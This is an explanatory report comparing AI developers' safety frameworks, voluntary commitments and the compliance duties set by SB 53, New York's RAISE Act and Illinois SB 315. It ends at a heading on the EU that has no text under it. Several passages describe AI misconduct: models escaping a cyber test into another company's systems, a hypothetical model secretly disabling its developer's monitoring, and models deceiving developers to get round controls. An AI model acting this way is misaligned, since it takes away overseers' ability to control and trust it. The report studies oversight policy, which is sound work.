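# Mandatory AI safety policies in research organisations and their effect on compliance

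## What makes a safety policy voluntary or mandatory?

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards each level of risk requires. (A model here is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude.) Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first framework into effect that September. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework by the end of 2025.

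At first, no law required AI developers to have a safety policy. Developers wrote them on their own initiative, or because they had promised governments that they would, as sixteen companies did around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Since 2025, laws in the European Union and several US states have begun to require large developers to have such a policy and to penalise those that break it. It is hard to test whether this requirement changes what developers do, because people use "mandatory" for several arrangements that have little in common.

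### What a framework contains

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, expect a framework to include a way to identify risks, a way to measure them against a limit, a set of safeguards, and rules about who decides. The risks that come up most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each one, a developer usually sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers further safeguards. It then tests whether its models have reached that level.

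The documents vary a good deal in how much of this they include. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full ability in testing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and security controls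 during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the higher threshold because it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to its report *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools (such as the ability to run code), and that a significant number of research workloads stayed on hold until they could meet a new security standard.

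The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 text, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In the summer of 2026, with Astra already in development, the company was still defining its stronger security requirements for research work.

### Who binds whom

A safety policy can be mandatory in two senses. An outside authority may require the organisation to follow it, and the organisation may require its own researchers to follow it. People arguing about mandatory safety policies tend to confuse these two requirements, but either can exist without the other.

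In relation to outside authorities, a policy is voluntary if the organisation may adopt, change or drop it without legal penalty under rules written specifically for such policies. General law still applies, so a company that lies to customers about its safety practices may break consumer protection rules even if nothing obliged it to have those practices. A policy is mandatory if an outside authority requires the organisation to have or follow it, with a consequence for failure. An internal mandate is a rule that an organisation makes binding on its own staff, whether or not any law requires it.

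| | Researchers are free to ignore the rule | Researchers must follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside authority binds the organisation** | A laboratory circulates a list of recommended tests, and each team decides whether to run them | A laboratory blocks work on a model until the work meets the laboratory's own security standard |
| **An outside authority binds the organisation** | The legal department publishes the policy that the law demands, and research teams carry on as before | The law requires the company to follow its policy, and the company refuses staff access to a model until the tests are complete |

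OpenAI's August measures belong in the top right cell. The company presented them as its own decision that went beyond its existing framework, but they were mandatory for staff. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, who described staff as "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the requirements.

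The bottom left cell is harder to document, since no company would advertise being in it, but OpenAI's policies illustrate how a company could drift towards it. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, and internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. A researcher who tries out an unreleased model may therefore be covered only by the Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite more freely than the legal document.

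### Degrees of obligation

There are several steps between free choice and law. The rule "test a model for cyberattack ability before staff use it", for example, applies to internal deployment, which means use of a model inside the company that built it, including before public release. The rule can have the same wording at every step, but the steps differ in who can change it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

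| Degree of obligation | Who can change the rule | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal guideline | The team or manager that wrote it | Colleagues, if anyone | An awkward conversation |
| Public pledge | The company | Journalists, outside researchers, staff who speak up | Reputation |
| Pledge to a government | The company can withdraw; new common wording needs agreement | The same people, plus officials who take an interest | Reputation and official goodwill |
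| Condition of funding or publication | The funder or the journal | Grant officers, editors, reviewers | The grant or the paper |
| Code that helps to show compliance with a law | The body responsible for the code | The regulator | The easier route to showing compliance, then any penalty in the law behind it |
| Statute with penalties | The legislature, though it may leave the content to the company | A regulator or public prosecutor | A fine or court order |
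| Licence | The licensing authority | The same authority, in advance | Permission to carry on |

Most frameworks began as public pledges. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", which implies that the company is free to revise it, and lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some revisions added checks. For example, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its management, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. But a company can also remove checks by revising its policy. If Anthropic had promised to run the cyber test before staff use and later changed its mind, it could publish a new version without the promise.

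A pledge to a government, however formal, is still voluntary in the sense used here. The government knows about the commitment, but the pledge adds no penalty for breaking it.

When a safety policy is a condition of funding or publication, an outsider can penalise researchers who don't comply. A funder could withhold the next instalment of a grant until it sees the cyber test results, and a journal could refuse a paper. The pressure to comply depends on how much the researcher needs the money or the publication. A university group may need both badly, but a company that pays for its own research and announces the results on its own website needs neither. These conditions therefore probably influence academic scientists more than the largest AI developers.

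Codes of practice combine voluntary and mandatory elements, because developers can choose whether to sign but are bound by the underlying law regardless. In the strong version, a legislature grants a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator treats anyone who follows the code as having met the law unless there is evidence to the contrary. Stelling and colleagues describe the EU Code of Practice more modestly, as a way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under either kind of code, a developer that declines to sign still has to satisfy the law and work out how to show that it does.

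A legislature can write the cyber test into the law itself, so that the company cannot change it, or it can require companies to write their own framework, publish it and comply with it. California took the second approach with large developers in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Under SB 53, a company whose framework says "test before staff use" risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it skips the test, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The company can also revise that commitment before it becomes inconvenient, as long as the framework still covers what the statute lists. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its legal framework within 30 days, with its reasons, which makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly but still leaves the decision to the company.

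A licence requires a company to satisfy an authority before its staff can use a model, as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine, whereas a statute with fines lets the company go ahead and holds it responsible afterwards. The closest equivalent in AI development is internal safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This resembles a licensing system, except that the company is both the applicant and the authority.

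The table ranks the steps by outside legal force, and a step with more legal force does not necessarily have more effect. A researcher whose account cannot access the model until the test results are in will comply, whatever the rule's legal status. But if a company could be fined under a clause that no court has interpreted, its researchers may never hear about the clause.

### Three kinds of compliance

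Suppose now that the cyber test is mandatory, and a company announces that it complies. The announcement could mean any of the following.

- *Formal compliance*: the required document or report exists and the company published it on time. Here, the company has a policy on its website that promises the test.
- *Procedural compliance*: the company carried out the steps that the policy prescribes. Its testers ran the cyber test before any member of staff used the model.
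- *Substantive compliance*: the conduct or the risk that the policy was written to change did change. Staff no longer work with models that could mount a serious cyberattack unless adequate safeguards are in place.

A company acting in good faith can still have a safety policy that does not bind it. The simplest way this happens is through permissive wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a policy says staff "may test models for cyberattack ability as appropriate", the company can show that it has a policy, but staff comply with it whether or not they run any tests.

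The test itself can also be too weak. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in ten. A test that allows one attempt will put its success rate at 10%. If the testers allow ten independent attempts and count the best result, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a threshold at 50%, the model passes as safe on the first version of the test and triggers safeguards on the second. The second is more realistic, because a real attacker would try again, but a rule that only requires the company to run "the cyber test" allows either version. OpenAI accepts the general point in its legal framework, which treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

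A milder version of this has happened in practice at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and published the shortfalls, which still appear on Anthropic's policy page (2026). Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, including best-of-N, the technique just described. Anthropic was assessing its own tests when it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, though it may well be right.

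The same review contains a contrasting case. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, a clear procedural failure. The company said the extra days produced better evaluations. If so, the breach served the purpose of the rule. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. Any organisation that writes its own rules can make such a change, and an outside observer could see it as either a sensible repair or a lowered standard.

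Even a well-designed test, run on time, may not achieve the rule's purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a cyber capabilities test and into another company's systems. A rule requiring tests before staff use would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the test.

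Outsiders can verify formal compliance online. Verifying procedural compliance requires access to internal records, and verifying substantive compliance requires some measure of the risk itself, which even the company often lacks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world.

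## What have AI developers promised voluntarily, and have they kept to it?

Outsiders seldom see a developer's internal records, so research on whether AI companies keep their promises mostly compares one set of public documents with another. Researchers have used this method to examine the commitments companies made to governments at the White House's request in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024.

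### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories said they would keep to eight commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

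Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to monitor compliance from outside the companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. They ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish.

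OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The mean was 53%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research societal risks, including privacy and harm to children | 55% |
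| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-team models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score. The abstract gives an average of 17%, and the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. The company-by-company results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Model weights come last either way, which is worrying because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

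A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence. A company that screens every employee who can reach its model weights and logs every download, but never mentions this in public, would score zero, as would a company that lets any engineer copy the weights to a laptop. The first company wouldn't have broken a promise by keeping quiet, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could weaken it. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator on weights, so the others could probably say more than they do.

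A point can be as misleading as a zero. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. It is unclear whether they shared anything about risks there, and only seven got the separate point for sharing information about risks.

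Some indicators were so vague that the scorers had to decide what would count. The commitments asked companies to "protect children", for example. Meta got the point because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two authors scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements before discussing the rest. Since about half of the scores were positive, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The rankings at the top and bottom are probably sound, but a gap of a few points between two companies in the middle means little.

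The 53% is the share of indicators for which companies had published adequate evidence. It doesn't follow that they kept 53% of their promises, still less that the promises caused what they did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but a company that wants to sell a model will do this anyway. To measure the pledge's effect, a researcher would need scores for the same companies before they signed, and ideally for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, after they had signed.

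The differences between signatories don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. But both groups of signatories had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that these companies promised to do what they were largely doing already.

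### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul pledge was easier to check, because it included a document and a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also covers what companies should do about severe risks:

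- assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they chose them;
- say in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

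The companies could change their approach as long as they told the public how and why, and they could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or would increase risk. Some people involved saw the pledge from the start as a step towards law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

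Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows officials were still adding names three days before the Paris summit. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said at the time of the Seoul summit that the company looked forward to discussing its framework in France.

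Whether the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, kept their commitments is a matter of judgement. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight failures out of twenty. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, although seventeen Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024.

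The deadline had a mixed effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, although Google DeepMind published its first version only days before the summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024 and G42's and Amazon's to 2025. NVIDIA published its framework late, and an earlier copy of METR's list puts it among the companies without one. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one component of the pledge.

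Ten of the original sixteen signatories eventually published a framework. Three of those ten already had one before the pledge, so it prompted at most seven. Some of the seven might have written one anyway, because the EU was already preparing rules for the same companies. Still, the pledge provides better evidence of an effect than the White House commitments do, because signatories promised a specific document that most of them did not yet have.

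### What the published frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework is only formal compliance, and several of the twelve frameworks omit parts of what the companies agreed to in Seoul. METR's December 2025 survey lists which frameworks contain capability thresholds and conditions for halting work. The table shows these findings alongside the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the same documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

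| Company | SaferAI score | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
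| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only half of the companies have all three elements. Cohere has none, although it promised at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

For the broader SaferAI scores, Stelling and colleagues turned risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". The criteria carry different weights within a group, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic's result, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about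 34%.

One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it is willing to accept. A good answer might give a level of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion, and many used words such as "severe" without saying what would count. The median score was zero on another criterion, whether an executive has specific responsibility for risk.

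The median overall score was 18%, on a deliberately demanding scale. Stelling and colleagues describe the scale as an aspiration and accept that AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices than airlines or nuclear operators. It is more useful to compare companies with what their peers already do. A framework that copied the best answer on every criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the best answers would add up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can't easily blame immature science for that, since many other industries already have rules about who decides and who audits.

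The ranking depends heavily on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's safety work more generally, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They took each document at face value, so their scores don't reflect whether a company follows its policy or does careful work that it writes little about.

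### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and released the final version of its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline. An earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, while the final version was still pending, xAI released its model Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version no longer contained those thresholds.

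This sequence shows how little a draft constrains a company, since xAI could release Grok 4 first and settle the rules afterwards. It doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because the model had crossed them. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for a model's test results, despite committing in its framework to share such results.

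METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, because its framework sets numerical limits on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). In its August 2025 text, xAI said that it would accept a model for deployment if the model's rate of dishonesty was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs. xAI deserves some credit for setting a limit that outsiders can check, which few of its competitors do. But the limit is so loose that xAI could comply with it and still release a model that lied in 49% of those tests.

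### Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a harder case because its framework had the highest SaferAI score and the company had done more than any other to establish the idea of such frameworks. Under version 2.2, which applied until the change, Anthropic would halt deployment or development if the safeguards for a capability threshold were not ready.

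Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for Anthropic's own safety work, and Risk Reports with provisions for external review. An appendix deals with commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the same structure. (Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties.)

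In its announcement, Anthropic said that two years of experience had shown it the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April 2026, it reported meeting two goals from the roadmap it now holds itself to. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These may well be useful, but a company can meet such goals without delaying a model, whereas the old pledge could have forced Anthropic to hold one back.

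Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, gave a more personal explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He thought they had partly misunderstood the old policy, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned in it that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself.

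Critics thought Anthropic had intended to give this impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and asked to what extent the company had broken its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI risk for decades, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty before the change.

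Part of the dispute is about what the earlier promises meant. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post quoted an older description of such policies, under which a company would delay a model "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter admitted that this did not explicitly promise to pause alone, but argued that it would be odd if the sentence carried the unstated condition "unless other companies are not also delaying". The same older text also discussed escape clauses and the danger that only responsible developers would hold back, which partly supports Karnofsky's account.

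*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sided with Anthropic. It argued that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of retaining commitments it won't follow. Whether the change does good overall would depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

Anthropic probably did not break its own policy's rules for making changes. Version 2.2 allowed the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that the company published the new text before it took effect. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it explains why, and Anthropic did explain. But the companies probably did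 not mean this clause to cover removing the promise itself.

The procedure matters little to anyone who had relied on the pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, mainly because it could let competitors get ahead. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. GovAI is right that an honest policy is better than one the company would ignore, but its argument also implies that the earlier pledge would not have held when it was needed.

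### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it.

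The external auditor is the most promising of these terms. An auditor with access to internal records could tell whether a company is protecting its model weights even if the company publishes nothing about their security. Wang and colleagues could not determine this from public documents. The public would learn the answer only if the auditor or the company published it. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that signed the accord and then dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under it.

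## Which laws require AI safety policies, and what do they demand?

Unlike the September accord, four laws back their requirements for large developers with penalties: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. All four leave most decisions about testing and acceptable risk to the developer, and none lists the exact tests to run or sets a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. The three American laws penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own policy. SB 53 was the first of these three, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording.

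### Who has duties under SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers), according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later rounds of training, so a company can pass the threshold by improving an older model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A frontier developer whose annual revenue rises from $300 million to $3 billion therefore doesn't face the heavier duties for large developers until the following January.

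SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about each model they release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue faces no fine under SB 53 for breaching these duties.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A safety framework does not have to mention discrimination or deepfakes to comply.

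### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting capability thresholds and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
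- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to serious incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out all of this;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

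SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to safety. For example, the company must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments. The duty to comply with the policy is stricter, but what it requires depends on the company's own wording.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval for the change and can apply it before telling the public. By contrast, version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy required the company to publish a change before it took effect.

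### What developers must report

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps the company took under its framework. The company can include this information in its model card. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

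Internal use doesn't require a transparency report, but the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public records requests.

Frontier developers of any size must also tell the Office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

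- someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

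The first item is weak because SB 53 does not require a developer to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt, however dangerous the model is.

### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The rule matters because the state doesn't routinely inspect developers and would probably learn of a skipped test from an employee or a later incident.

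The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These rules don't cover researchers with no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

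A large developer can incur a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### A model release under SB 53

A hypothetical company, Calder, earned $800 million last year. It plans to use 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a new model and 0.6 × 10²⁶ to refine it, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶.

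- In January, Calder starts training. It is a frontier developer from the first day because it intends to cross the threshold, and last year's revenue makes it a large one. It must have a framework on its website. The framework promises to give the model ten attempts at each task in a cyberattack test before staff use it, and to add safeguards if it succeeds at half of the tasks.
- In April, testers run the test and the model succeeds at 30% of the tasks. Staff begin to use the model, and Calder includes a summary of its internal risk assessment in its next report to the Office of Emergency Services.
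- In June, Calder releases the model and publishes its transparency report on the same day. It doesn't have to ask permission or wait for anyone to read the report.
- In July, engineers discover that the model has been disabling Calder's monitoring during ordinary work and hiding the fact. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, Calder has 15 days to report it. Calder makes that judgement first, though the Attorney General could challenge it.
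- In August, Calder decides that ten attempts take too long and changes its framework to one. It has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.

All of this is lawful, including the last step, which makes the test much easier to pass.

Now suppose Calder skipped the test in April and claimed in June to have run it. The Attorney General could accuse it of failing to follow its framework, making a false statement and publishing a defective transparency report. If a court counted these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or about 0.4% of Calder's annual revenue.

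### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Negotiations brought the act close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and no longer includes third-party audits or whistleblower protections.

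Some of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and raises penalties to $3 million for each violation after the first. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten matters. A company needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

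New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements, so the state could tighten its requirements without passing a new law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contact details, so filing it is closer to registering than to obtaining a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

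Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which requires audits for large developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the state's House unanimously. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later.

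From then on, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can forbid the auditor to copy it or take it off the premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

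These terms are much firmer than the White House accord's promise of an external auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An Illinois auditor checks whether Calder complied with the law and, through it, with its own framework, so the auditor could discover that Calder had skipped its cyberattack test. But if Calder had cut the test to one attempt and disclosed the change, the auditor could recommend improvements but would have no clear basis for finding a violation.

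### How the EU's approach differs

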